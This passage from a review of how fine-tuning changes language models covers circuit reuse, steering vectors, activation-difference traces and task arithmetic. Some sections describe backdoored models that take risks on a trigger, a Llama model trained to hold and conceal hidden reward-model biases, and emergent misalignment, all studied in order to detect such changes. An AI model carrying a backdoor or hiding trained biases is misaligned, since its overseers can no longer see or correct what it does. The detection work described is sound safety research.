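Randomly chosen circuits of the same size scored between 0 and 1 per cent. In the arithmetic models, the 72 heads alone did better than the full Llama-7B, so training had improved the existing circuit.

The circuit also worked the same way in all four models. Most heads in its middle groups transmit the position of the right object in the list, rather than its name or the letter on its box. When the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from a prompt whose answer was the third object, the model named the third object in the prompt it was reading. A final group of heads uses this position to fetch the object.

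Prakash and colleagues then ran Llama-7B and a version fine-tuned on arithmetic on the same prompts, and copied head outputs from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, and copying those of the heads that pass on the position also gave a large gain. Llama-7B can therefore use the fine-tuned model's activations directly, which is good evidence that the two models still share a coordinate system. The result is weaker evidence about where training made its improvement, because the fetching heads come last and their outputs would reflect any improvement in earlier heads.

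When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit from scratch in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads in each, a set that roughly contained the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so these models use the same method as the original but carry it out with more than twice as many heads. The evidence covers one task and three fine-tunes, and it would not reveal changes inside the MLPs because the researchers counted every MLP as part of the circuit.

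### When the base model can't do the task

Llama-7B could already track boxes fairly well before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that we should expect fine-tuning to reuse existing circuits in such cases, and they chose tasks that the base model mostly fails. Full fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, from 18 to 79 per cent on sums with numbers up to 300, from 16 to 92 per cent on continuing number sequences, and from 19 to 91 per cent on least common multiples.

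They describe a circuit as *nodes*, the heads and MLPs, joined by *edges*, the connections through which one node's output reaches a later node's input. Each edge gets a score that estimates how much the model's output would change if the edge carried the signal from a corrupted problem, such as one with a minus sign in place of a plus:

score = |(e_corrupted − e_clean) · average gradient|

Here e is the signal on the edge, and the gradient, averaged over five points between the clean and corrupted values, measures how sensitive the model's loss is to that signal. The top 5 per cent of edges make up the circuit. Wang and colleagues recomputed the circuit at ten checkpoints during training.

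Fine-tuning mostly kept the same attention heads and MLPs but changed the connections between them. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Fine-tuning added nodes mostly in the middle and later layers, added and removed edges mainly in the middle layers, and hardly changed the early layers.

Some of this contrast probably comes from the measurement, since a node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does, so nodes will usually look more stable than edges. But the edge changes are still informative. When the researchers gave a larger LoRA rank to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on number sequences was 92.2 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for five layers chosen at random. The other four tasks gained between 0.5 and 5.2 points.

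The stability of the nodes also means less here than in the box-tracking study. Before fine-tuning, the circuit for addition and subtraction reproduced 77.5 per cent of the base model's performance, but the base model got most of the answers wrong. The circuit therefore captured whatever Pythia does with these problems, which may not be an early version of arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues also compared circuits for different tasks. The circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 of its 100 strongest edges with the circuit for multiplication and division, and 42 with the circuit for number sequences. The overlap is considerable, but all of these circuits come from the same base model and process similar-looking text.

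Other new structure may be in the MLPs. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, studied models specialised for medicine, code and mathematics. They subtracted the base model's weights from each fine-tune's and measured how much of the change lay along the main directions of the original weight matrix. Call the change T, and let U contain those main directions as columns. The measure is

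alignment = ‖UUᵀT‖ / ‖T‖

An alignment of 1 means that training only strengthened or weakened directions that the matrix already used. Alignment was between 0.75 and 0.99 for the attention matrices, but only 0.20 to 0.46 for the two matrices that lead into an MLP's neurons. Tanwar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning refines attention and writes new information into the MLPs.

The shapes of the matrices account for part of this difference. The matrices leading into the neurons map each vector to a much longer one, so their existing directions can't span the output space, and even a random change would fall partly outside them. The matrix leading out of the neurons maps to a shorter vector, so it doesn't have this limit, and its alignment was at least 0.975. The low scores are compatible with new knowledge in the MLPs, but they aren't strong evidence for it.

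### Many tasks in one model or one task per copy

The studies so far compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) also compared a copy of Llama 2 7B trained on more than 60 language tasks, including translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis, with separate copies each trained on one of those tasks.

They compared the models with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Feed the same n inputs to two models, and put their activations in the rows of matrices Y and Z. The products YYᵀ and ZZᵀ then record how similar each model makes every pair of inputs. After centring these two tables, and calling them K and L,

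CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is 1 if the two models arrange the inputs in the same way, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. CKA can therefore compare models with different coordinates, but it can't show that they share a direction.

In the early layers, the single-task copies stayed close to the original Llama 2, while the many-task model had moved away from them on many tasks. From layer 10 to layer 15, the many-task model became very similar to each single-task copy, and it stayed fairly similar up to the last layer. The original model resembled the copies less and less in later layers, especially for translation, summarisation and other tasks that next-word prediction seems to teach poorly. Zhao and colleagues call layers 1 to 9 shared, 10 to 15 transitional and 16 to 32 refining.

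Zhao and colleagues call layers 1 to 9 "shared" because the many-task model differs from the specialists there, which they take as a sign that it learned more general representations. The measurements are consistent with this interpretation but don't directly test whether different tasks use the same features. The division of layers into three groups also did not carry over to seven tasks left out of training, for which the researchers could not identify any transitional layers.

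The single-task copies are the more relevant models for the idea that separately trained behaviours share a structure. Their early layers resemble one another because none of them changed much from Llama 2. Only the model that learned the tasks together formed something different in those layers.

### Four fine-tunes of a small chat model

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) looked for finer changes than CKA can detect and fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, each on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school mathematics problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The tool-calling copy trained on only 50 examples, and the other three trained on 2,000.

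Chopra compared the base model's activations with those of each fine-tuned model on the same text, and their cosine similarity was at least 0.960 at all three layers examined. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model. In layer 22 of 26, the cosine similarity between the resulting lists of features was lower, at 0.557 for the sentence-judging model, about 0.71 for the mathematics and refusal models, and 0.873 for the tool-calling model.

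The two measurements are compatible because a large part that training leaves alone can hide a small part that it changes, as with the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). The autoencoder also sets any feature below a threshold to zero, so a slight shift can switch a feature on or off. The lower figures don't show how much of the change matters for behaviour. Some of the difference may also come from the autoencoder itself, since others have found that one trained on a base model can poorly reconstruct its fine-tunes' activations.

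Chopra also examined the directions along which the activation differences varied most from token to token. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89 per cent of the variance in each of the four fine-tunes. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 17 to 33 per cent, so the variation was more spread out. These percentages describe only the variation around the average difference, which Chopra subtracted before the analysis. That average is the part that the study of narrow fine-tunes found so readable.

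Finally, Chopra pushed the base model's activations along the directions that disturbed the most features, and recorded which features switched on or off. At layer 22, features related to computer code were four of the ten most disturbed for the sentence-judging model and five of the twenty most disturbed for the mathematics model, though neither had trained on code. These counts are too small to be strong evidence of a structure common to unrelated fine-tunes. Some features may also switch on or off under almost any push, and random pushes of the same size would show whether they do.

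The evidence that refusal training acts unusually early in the network is similarly weak. Chopra counted 30 disturbed features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but the method selects ten features for each unusual direction, so these counts represent three directions and one. Chopra compared each of the four fine-tunes with the base model but not with one another, so it is unclear whether they moved in similar directions.

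### Whether new facts join an existing map

In all of this work the fine-tuned models start from a common base, so whatever they share could come from that base. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, removed that possibility by training models from scratch. The training data covered 5,075 real cities, each identified only by a code such as c_0865, and the models never saw coordinates. The seven tasks were about the cities' geometry, such as finding the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or whether two lines between cities cross.

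Models trained on a single task usually developed internal maps from which a linear probe could read the cities' positions, but the maps had very different shapes. Models trained on two or three tasks had more similar maps, even when they had no task in common. In layers 4 to 6, the average CKA between models with no shared tasks levelled off at about 0.85. The most likely explanation is that the tasks concern the same cities, and fewer internal maps work for several tasks than for one. Inheritance can't explain the similarity.

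Park then fine-tuned a model that had learned all seven tasks. The new data introduced 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, which Park calls Atlantis, through only one task. It also included some of the original data and a small sample of the other tasks. If the model used one map for all the tasks, it should have been able to learn about the new cities through one task and use them in the others. Training on angles had roughly that effect, but after training on distances, the model could use the new cities only in questions about distance.

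Park expected a model fine-tuned on two tasks to do as well on each question type as the better of the two corresponding single-task models, but pairs that included distance did worse. To find where the models had placed the new Atlantis cities, Park trained a probe to read coordinates from the representations of 4,000 original cities and applied it to the new ones. Its errors were nearly ten times larger for models whose fine-tuning had included distance than for the others. A model trained on Atlantis from the start of pretraining placed it as accurately as any other city, so its mid-ocean location did not cause the errors.

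This failure differs from the one in the arithmetic study, where Pythia had no good method for the sums, so training had to rewire it. Park's model already had an accurate map that it used for all seven tasks, but training on distance still stored the new cities elsewhere. Further training may therefore not update a representation that a model uses for many tasks. Models trained only on distance also had maps least like those of models trained on other single tasks, which suggests a way to predict such failures. Park stresses that this link is only a correlation in small synthetic models and that its mechanism is unknown.

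### Inherited and newly formed structure

Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations and Goat-7B on arithmetic, but both use the same 72 attention heads to track what each box contains. They share these heads because both started as Llama-7B, so the overlap is not evidence that conversations and arithmetic taught them a common representation of boxes. The same caution applies when the heads that respond to a trained trigger overlap with those that encode a text's language, or when different harmful datasets shift models within a persona subspace that existed before the training.

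To show that training created a common structure, researchers would have to find something that two fine-tunes share and their base model lacks. Comparing activation or weight differences helps, because subtracting the base model removes whatever training left unchanged. Tanwar and colleagues compared the weight changes of four Qwen2.5 fine-tunes. The medical model's changes were perpendicular to those of the code and mathematics models, while code and mathematics overlapped somewhat. So most of what these models have in common comes from the base model, and most of what training added is specific to the domain. However, this evidence isn't conclusive, since two unrelated weight changes can still have similar effects on activations.

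Two fine-tuned models may differ from their base model in the same way partly because of the base model itself. If it already has a direction for giving reckless advice, for example, two datasets may both teach their models to move along it. Park's models also show that common subject matter can produce similar structures in models that have no base model in common, so two fine-tunes trained on related data may resemble each other for that reason alone.

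The claim about prompts could still be true. A prompt could act on an inherited structure and bring out a different trained behaviour in each fine-tune that uses it. But if the structure is inherited, the same prompt should also move the base model's activations along it, without producing either behaviour. Running the prompt through the base model would therefore help to separate the activation that the prompt causes without fine-tuning from the behaviour that fine-tuning connected to the structure.

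## Trained behaviours that reduce to a single vector

Training Pythia on arithmetic rewired many of its connections, but fine-tuning can also change a model much more simply. The clearest cases come from experiments on *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts scattered across its training data. For example, a model might train on the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities. No training example gives the city's real name, yet the fine-tuned model can sometimes say that City 12345 is Tokyo and answer further questions about it. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in several such cases the fine-tuning does little more than add one vector to the model's activations.

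### Training one matrix in one layer

The experiments used Gemma 3 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, and four kinds of training data, one of which was for the city task. In the second task, the model chose between a risky and a safe option in many invented scenarios. The correct choice was always the risky option or always the safe one, but the data never said which option was risky. The model was then tested on whether it would describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious. In the third, the model predicted the output of a function, such as 3x + 2, that had a meaningless codename, and was tested on whether it could describe the function in words and in code. In the fourth, the model was given a backdoor, meaning that it learned to take risks when a trigger was present and to play safe otherwise. It was then tested on whether it could report that it had a backdoor.

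Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the model with LoRA, one with adapters on the MLPs in every layer and the other with an adapter only on the output matrix of one layer's MLP. On the risk task, the one-layer version did as well as the full one when its adapter was between layers 20 and 30, and it did best at layer 22. On the functions and cities tasks, the full version almost completely failed the tests. The one-layer version did well on the functions and had some success with the cities, probably because a smaller adapter is less likely to overfit.

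The best layer was different for each task. For Tokyo it was layer 15, and for 3x + 2 it was layer 2.

### What the adapter adds to an activation

An adapter on this matrix adds BAx to the MLP's output, where x is the list of the neurons' values. (LoRA also multiplies BAx by a constant, which the following example leaves out.) Suppose that x has two numbers, the output has three, and the adapter has rank two. Let the rows of A be (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let the columns of B be (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5). Three different inputs then give these results:

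| Input x | Ax | Added vector BAx |
|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) | (1.0, 0.1) | (3, 4, 0.5) |
| (0.95, 1.05) | (2.0, −0.1) | (6, 8, −0.5) |
| (0.55, −0.45) | (0.1, 1.0) | (0.3, 0.4, 5) |

If the base model's MLP outputs (10, 2, 1) for the first input, the fine-tuned model's MLP outputs (13, 6, 1.5). The vectors that the adapter adds for the first two inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the second is about twice as long. Those for the first and third inputs have a cosine similarity of only 0.20. A rank-two adapter can therefore push activations in very different directions at different tokens, and training determines whether it does.

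Wang and colleagues used rank-64 adapters, which could add vectors anywhere in a 64-dimensional space. A rank-one adapter can add vectors only along a single line, so its vectors would be parallel by construction.

They recorded the added vector at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. In every task except the backdoor, which they left out of this analysis, almost all of the 780 cosines between pairs of these 40 vectors had an absolute value close to 1. Although 64 dimensions were available in training, the adapter's output ended up along roughly one line, even on the passage unrelated to the task.

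This shows that the adapter's outputs lie along one direction, but not that the adapter adds a constant vector. The absolute cosine would also be 1 if the output reversed sign from one token to the next, or if it were ten times larger at some tokens than at others. The measurement also used only two texts for each task.

### Putting a fixed vector in the adapter's place

A stronger test is to replace the adapter with a fixed vector. Wang and colleagues calculated the vector's direction in two ways. One was the average of the adapter's vectors on the training examples, after scaling each to length one. The other was the first principal component of those vectors, the line that captures most of their variation. They set the fixed vector's length to the average component of the adapter's vectors in that direction. On the function 3x + 2, the fixed vectors came close to the adapter's results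 in the early layers, but they varied more between runs and generalised less well. Most, but not all, of the adapter's effect was therefore constant.

They then froze the whole model and trained only a randomly initialised vector, without an adapter. On the tests for risk, functions and cities, this vector matched or outperformed the LoRA fine-tunes.

In the risk task, the vector was added at the last token before the answer. In the functions and cities tasks, it was added only at the codename's tokens, so it had no direct effect on the rest of the text. In these last two tasks, the vector acts more like a definition of the codename than a general push on the model's behaviour.

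Wang and colleagues hypothesise that such a small change generalises so widely because the base model already has a representation of, for example, risk-taking, which it uses in many circuits. In their account, training finds a vector that activates this representation. This improves the model's answers on the training data and also changes everything else that depends on the representation, including how the model describes itself.

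Some of their evidence fits this well. When they multiplied the vector for safe choices by the model's final matrix, the words it promoted most included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several other languages, along with the unrelated word "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo promoted nothing recognisable.

Other results complicate the hypothesis. The trained vectors for codenames had very low cosine similarity to the difference between the model's activations on the codename and on the thing it stands for, even though adding that difference in an early layer does work. Five training runs on the same function, with different random starting points, also produced vectors that were not very similar to one another.

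Different vectors can each produce the behaviour on their own. Two fine-tunes could therefore have nearly perpendicular vectors and still have learned the same thing, so a difference in direction does not show that their behaviours differ.

### A constant vector with a conditional effect

A vector that is the same on every prompt can produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained such a vector on the backdoor task and added it to the last token of every prompt. The model then took risks when the trigger was present and played safe when it was not, with close to 100 per cent accuracy on new prompts of the same kind.

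Their explanation involves attention heads, which determine how much to take from each earlier token by comparing a *query*, computed at the current token, with a *key* at the earlier one. The added vector may change the last token's query so that it matches the keys at the trigger. The heads would then bring over information that favours the risky option only when the trigger is in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries with the base model's in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary.

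However, the model with the vector failed the test of out-of-context reasoning. It could not reliably report that it had a backdoor, and it scored lower than the base model. The LoRA fine-tunes also failed, so the experiment can't show whether some out-of-context reasoning needs more than a single vector.

### Models that describe what they learned

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested the idea on more complicated behaviours. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to take economic risks and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write insecure code. A larger Gemma 2 model learned a game called Make Me Say, in which it has to get the user to say a secret word without saying the word itself or letting the user guess it. The word was "ring" in one version and "spring" in another.

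The researchers measured self-reports instead of the behaviours themselves. For example, they asked the models trained on insecure code, "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table shows the proportion of answers they classified as self-aware.

| Change to the model | Risky decisions | Insecure code | Make Me Say ("ring") | Make Me Say ("spring") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA in every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
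| Rank-one LoRA on one matrix | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from LoRA activations | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison. An adapter that can only add multiples of one vector at one layer matched a LoRA in every layer on risky decisions and insecure code, although the LoRA can change the model in many more ways. The paper gives the LoRA's rank as 32 in one place and 64 in another. The one-layer adapter fell behind by 6 and 12 points on Make Me Say, which Bozoukov and colleagues attribute to the game's more complex behaviour and language. They also chose the best layer for each task, which gives the one-layer adapters some advantage.

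The steering vectors come close to the rank-one adapter that Bozoukov and colleagues use as a baseline. This is less surprising than the equivalent result at rank 64, because a rank-one adapter is already nearly a steering vector. Even so, the extracted vector lost 9 points on insecure code. On "spring" it was 15 points below the LoRA in every layer, while the vector trained directly was 7 points below. All the methods scored 1.00 on risky decisions, so those results don't distinguish them.

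The scores measure self-description, so they don't show that a vector can replace the whole fine-tune. A vector might make a model say that its code is insecure without making it write insecure code.

Bozoukov and colleagues also asked whether the models use one representation of self-awareness for several behaviours. They trained two copies of the Qwen model, one on risky decisions and one on insecure code, and found cosine similarities between the resulting vectors of −0.27 to 0.19. These numbers are weak evidence that the two behaviours have separate representations, because Wang and colleagues found low cosine similarities even between repeated runs on a single function.

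A transfer test gives better evidence. When the researchers asked about code and added a vector from the risk task, only 18 to 22 per cent of answers were self-aware. When they asked about risk and added a vector from the code task, 10 or 11 per cent were. The vectors are therefore not interchangeable. Bozoukov and colleagues also removed from each vector the part that pointed along the other task's vector, which left its effect almost unchanged. This result was nearly certain in advance, because even at a cosine of −0.27, the largest in the comparison, the removed part is only 7 per cent of the vector's squared length.

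### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

The adapter that Wang and colleagues trained on risky choices pushed the model's activations in the same direction on a passage about Nelson as on those choices. If fine-tunes often do this, researchers should be able to learn what a model was trained on by comparing it with its base model on any text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that this worked for its 33 fine-tunes, using the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations on the first few tokens of web pages.

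The researchers steered with this average difference and also translated it into words. They gave the fine-tuned model a prompt that shows a few words, each repeated after an arrow, replaced the activation at the last token with a scaled-up version of the average difference, and recorded which words the model predicted next. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and the type of training. The top words for the model trained to prefer cats included "cat" and "kitty".

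They then gave the words and some steered text to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. A second model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5. For a model trained on false facts, a 2 meant the agent had identified the topic, such as baking cakes. Higher grades required specific facts, such as the instruction to bake at 450 degrees.

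| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, no prompts to the models | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Without activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The trace does not depend on LoRA. It was slightly stronger when the researchers retrained three of the models by full fine-tuning. It was also readable when they compared the fine-tuned chat models with the raw pretrained models. That difference includes everything the models learned in becoming chat models, so the effects of the narrow training were evidently detectable among those of much longer training.

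### Why the trace looks like overfitting

The researchers suspect overfitting because the training documents are all about cakes. A constant push towards cakes should help on these documents and hurt on other text, but training includes no other text, so the push is never penalised.

To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tune's activation along the trace with the same part of the base model's activation. This removes what training added and keeps what the base model already had. In the earlier example, where the activations were (4, 5) and (1, 1) and their difference was (3, 4), the part along the trace changes from 1.28 times the difference to 0.28 times, rather than to zero.

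After this replacement, a Qwen and a Llama model did worse on the training data and better on web text, as expected. A Gemma model did worse on both, but its performance on web text fell about as much when the researchers made the same replacement along control directions, taken from differences between the base model's activations. They think this Gemma model had changed too much from the base model for the replacement to be harmless.

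A little ordinary text in the training data also weakens the trace. Adding one web document for every ten of the 40,000 synthetic documents about false facts reduced it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting, and with twice as much web text as synthetic text, steering had almost no more effect than in the comparison models. The added web text impaired learning of the false facts most in the small Llama model, whose trace fell to the comparison level even at the one-in-ten ratio.

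Most commercial models learn from much more varied data than these narrow datasets. When the researchers compared three pretrained models with their ordinary chat versions, they found no clear trace of the chat training, but they could have missed something specific because they had to use a public chat dataset in place of the real training data. Models trained to interpret medical, food or satellite images had a faint trace, and their training samples were less alike than those in the narrow datasets. A clearly readable trace therefore seems to need training data with a single theme.

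This limits how far the single-vector results generalize. Safety researchers often train models on narrow data to investigate problems that might arise in real models, and the study warns that the narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins. Wang and colleagues' tasks are also uniform, since the right answer in every risk example calls for the same preference. A constant vector works well for such data but would work poorly for chat training, where a model has to be brief with one user and thorough with another.

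### Comparing outputs instead of activations

A weaker trace may still be detectable by another method. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. For a text x and a candidate token v, they compute

Δ_v(x) = score of v in the fine-tune − score of v in the base model

At each of the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 web pages, they list the 100 candidate tokens whose scores rose the most, then find which candidates appear on the lists most often. The method needs no access to the models' activations, and it can detect tokens that became more likely but are still too unlikely to appear in the model's answers.

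Kocher and colleagues tested the method on a small Qwen model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, varying the amount of web text in the training data. At every mixture, up to twice as much web text as synthetic text, the method found more relevant tokens than the activation differences did, and an agent that saw its tokens also did better. Mixing in ordinary text therefore seems to weaken the readable trace without removing the underlying change. However, the comparison covers only one family of fine-tunes. It also read the activation differences by multiplying them by the final matrix, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* had found weaker than reading them with the word-repetition prompt.

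A harder case was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases. Its developers had taught it false claims about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training, and had then trained it to conceal them. For example, it was taught that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate, and penalise a particular feature of the programming language Kotlin. The method's top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", and Kocher and colleagues related its tokens to at least a third of the biases. They already knew the biases when they made these matches, and some tokens, such as "math" and "Tech", are general enough to fit many topics.

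The result also depended on the text used to compare the models. The comparison produced words related to chocolate and chemical elements on English web pages, words for colours on multilingual text, and "odds" on school mathematics problems. The colour words match a bias about colour words in Spanish answers, and "odds" matches a bias about how to write probabilities. A single vector added everywhere would not by itself produce this pattern, so at least some of what this model learned depends on context.

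Kocher and colleagues also group the changes by finding tokens that tend to rise together. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one group concerned baking and another programming. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents, which shows that the model had learned the formatting of its training data as well as the content.

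### Task or topic

Adding a vector that represents a task should make a model perform that task, while adding one that only biases the model towards a topic should make it mention the topic more often. The experiments in this section differ in how well they can distinguish these two cases because they add their vectors to different models.

Wang et al. and Bozoukov et al. added their vectors to the base model, which had not been trained on the task. If the base model then shows what the fine-tuned model learned, the vector must supply everything the base model lacked. The study of narrow traces instead added its vectors to the fine-tuned models. A model that has learned false facts about cakes already has them in its weights, so a vector that only turns the conversation to cakes could bring them out. The steered text resembled the training data, but the vector may not have contained any of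 the facts.

The function task provides the best evidence for a representation. A bias towards arithmetic would not be enough for the model to output 3x + 2 as the meaning of a codename instead of some other formula. The vector has to be specific to that formula, and it can be, because the base model can already multiply by three and add two. This resembles the function vectors of Todd and colleagues, which seem to refer to a procedure that the model already has.

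The models with false facts are different, because the base model had no such facts for a vector to refer to. Each set of documents covered a topic and made between 5 and 15 particular claims about it. One constant vector is unlikely to hold them all, which fits the agents' grades, since the agents usually identified the topic but seldom the details. Similarly, the token "Kotlin" identifies the subject of one hidden bias, but not what the model learned about it.

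The distinction may not apply to a trait such as caution. A model that leans towards the safe option in every situation is cautious, so a constant push can be all it learned. This is less clear for emergent misalignment. When the researchers added ordinary chat data to the harmful advice on finance, medicine and extreme sports, the trace became weaker, but the models' misalignment decreased only slightly, if at all. Much of the trace in those models was therefore probably a bias towards the subject of the advice, which the misalignment didn't need.

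## What unrelated fine-tunes have in common

Each constant vector in the previous section came from a single fine-tune. The first comparisons of unrelated fine-tunes used the models' weights instead of their activations.

### Adding and subtracting weight changes

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated everything that fine-tuning changes as one long vector. Let θ_pre be the list of all the base model's weights, and θ_t the same list after fine-tuning on task t. The *weight task vector* is

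τ_t = θ_t − θ_pre

and an edited model has the weights

θ_new = θ_pre + λτ

where λ is a strength that the researchers choose on held-out data. With τ = τ_t and λ = 1, the edited model is simply the fine-tune. Using −τ_t moves the base model away from the task, and using τ_1 + τ_2 should give a model that can do both tasks, without any further training.

They tested subtraction on toxic text. After they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, 57 per cent of its outputs were toxic, compared with 4.8 per cent for the base model. Subtracting the vector from the base model lowered its share of toxic outputs to 0.8 per cent and only slightly worsened its predictions of ordinary text. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

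To test addition, they made eight copies of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, and trained each on a different kind of image, such as cars, textures or handwritten digits. Adding two of the vectors to the base model gave, on average, 98.9 per cent of the accuracy that the two specialists reached on their own tasks. Adding all eight gave at most 91.2 per cent.

A third operation resembles the arithmetic that Todd and colleagues later did with function vectors. Ilharco and colleagues built a classifier of positive and negative Yelp reviews without using any labelled Yelp reviews. They took the vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added the vector for predicting plain Yelp text and subtracted the one for predicting plain Amazon text. In a small T5 model, this raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 88.6 per cent for the Amazon classifier to 89.9 per cent, while fine-tuning on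 labelled Yelp reviews reached 91.1 per cent. The gain is modest, but it suggests that a weight change has a part for the task and a part for the subject matter.

### Why the sums work

An early explanation was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model responds to the change almost linearly. Its output f on an input x would then be

f(x; θ_pre + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + τ · ∇f(x; θ_pre)

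where the gradient ∇f measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. The effects of two task vectors would simply add.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on the same eight image tasks. In the smallest CLIP model they used, adding all eight vectors gave an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent, compared with 57.1 per cent when they added the same vectors in a linear approximation of the model. The accuracy of the summed model therefore depends partly on nonlinear effects that the approximation leaves out.

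Their alternative is a property called *weight disentanglement*. A model has it if, for any strengths α,

f(x; θ_pre + Σ α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ_pre + α_t τ_t) when x belongs to task t

f(x; θ_pre + Σ α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ_pre) when x belongs to none of the tasks

Each vector then changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. Real models come close to this when their weights are near the base model's, but less so when the vectors are scaled up. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the linear approximation instead of the ordinary model reduced interference between the vectors and raised the accuracy of the eight-way sum to 76.5 per cent.

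Pretraining seems to make it possible to combine fine-tunes by adding their vectors. Specialists fine-tuned from random weights in the same network averaged 48.5 per cent on their own tasks, but adding their vectors together gave only 5.5 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent for the untrained network.

Disentanglement describes what happens when the sums work, but does less to explain why. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose a cause in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*. In the linear approximation, the vector for task j does not affect task t if τ_j · ∇f(x; θ_pre) = 0 for every input x from task t. They prove that this holds when the base model uses entirely separate internal features for the two tasks. They also say that real models rarely do so, because different tasks often rely on the same features, and that this overlap causes interference. The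 proof relies on the linear approximation that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found inadequate for CLIP, so it is more useful as an idealised picture than as an account of any particular model.

### Adding up is not the same as sharing

According to the theory, the sum of two task vectors works on both tasks when neither vector affects the other's task. The success of these sums therefore suggests that fine-tuned behaviours do not have a common structure.

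A shared part can even make merging harder. Suppose that two tasks change three weights by (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). Their sum is (3, 3, 2), which keeps each task's own change to the first two weights but doubles the shared change to the third. Halving the sum corrects the third weight but halves the changes to the other two. To address this problem, *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (2026) proposes splitting the vectors into common parts and unique remainders and combining each kind by a different rule.

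Ilharco and colleagues found that weight task vectors are usually nearly perpendicular, with the highest cosine similarities between related tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits and recognising house numbers. They suggest that this is why the vectors can be added with little interference. However, *No Task Left Behind* (2025) reports that the cosine similarity between vectors is a poor predictor of how well a merged model performs.

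Weight changes with a low cosine can also have a common structure, because they can combine the same few directions within a matrix in different ways. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular but lie in the same plane. In a CLIP-sized vision model, *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) found an average cosine of only 0.083 between fine-tunes for different tasks, but the overlap between the subspaces that the changes used was 0.179, about ten times the 0.018 expected for random subspaces. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and describes many fine-tunes with one common set of directions in each layer, plus a short list of coefficients for each task. Only the coefficients differ between tasks, so two fine-tunes can use the same directions without learning related behaviours.

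### Adding activation differences

Activations behave similarly to weights. According to *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), when two weight task vectors are added to a model, its activations are approximately a combination of those of the two separate fine-tunes. In *Delta Activations* (2025), Xu, Sethi and colleagues asked whether activation differences could show what a language model had been trained on.

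Each fine-tune and its base model received five generic prompts phrased as requests but containing no real task. The differences between their activations at the last token in the final layer were then averaged.

The fine-tunes covered law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and programming. For each of three base models, the researchers trained three copies per domain on separate sets of 3,000 examples, which made 15 fine-tunes. They then used the *silhouette score* to measure how well the copies from each domain clustered. If a is a model's average distance to the others in its domain and b its average distance to the nearest other domain, its score is

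(b − a) / max(a, b)

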